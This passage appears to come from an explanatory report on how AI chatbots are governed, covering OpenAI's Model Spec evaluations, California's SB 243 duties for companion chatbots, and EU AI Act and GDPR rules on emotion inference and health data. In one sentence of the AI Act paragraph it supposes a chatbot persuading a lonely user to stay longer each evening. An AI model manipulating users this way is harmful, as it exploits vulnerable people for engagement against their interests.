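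These texts describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in the new Spec that its released models do not yet fully follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Spec. The most informative tests of tracking would be long conversations in which the user changes their mind, because a model can follow each rule in a single exchange and still apply an old preference as the conversation continues.

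### Companion chatbots and emotion recognition in law

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including by referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default show a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break.

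Under SB 243, the duty to make a crisis referral depends on what the user expresses, so the law does not clearly require a chatbot to infer danger that a user only hints at. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. It will be impossible to tell from that number alone how many users in danger a chatbot missed or how many referrals were unnecessary. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

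The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice. A chatbot that infers sadness only from the content of typed messages therefore falls outside the definition. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices likewise exclude inference from written text, but they include inference from the way someone types. A support product could come under the rules when a user switches from typing to speaking, if it analyses their voice for emotion.

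The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere it generally treats such systems as high-risk and requires those who deploy them to inform the people concerned. These rules don't cover text chatbots, but the Act's separate ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques applies whatever data a system uses. That ban is limited to techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so it might not cover persuading a lonely user to stay another half hour each evening.

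EU data protection law applies more broadly to text. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask to see personal data about them and have inaccurate data corrected. Health data has extra protection, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection can cover data that reveals sensitive information only indirectly. A saved note reading "possible depression" would therefore probably count as health data, even if the user never mentioned depression.
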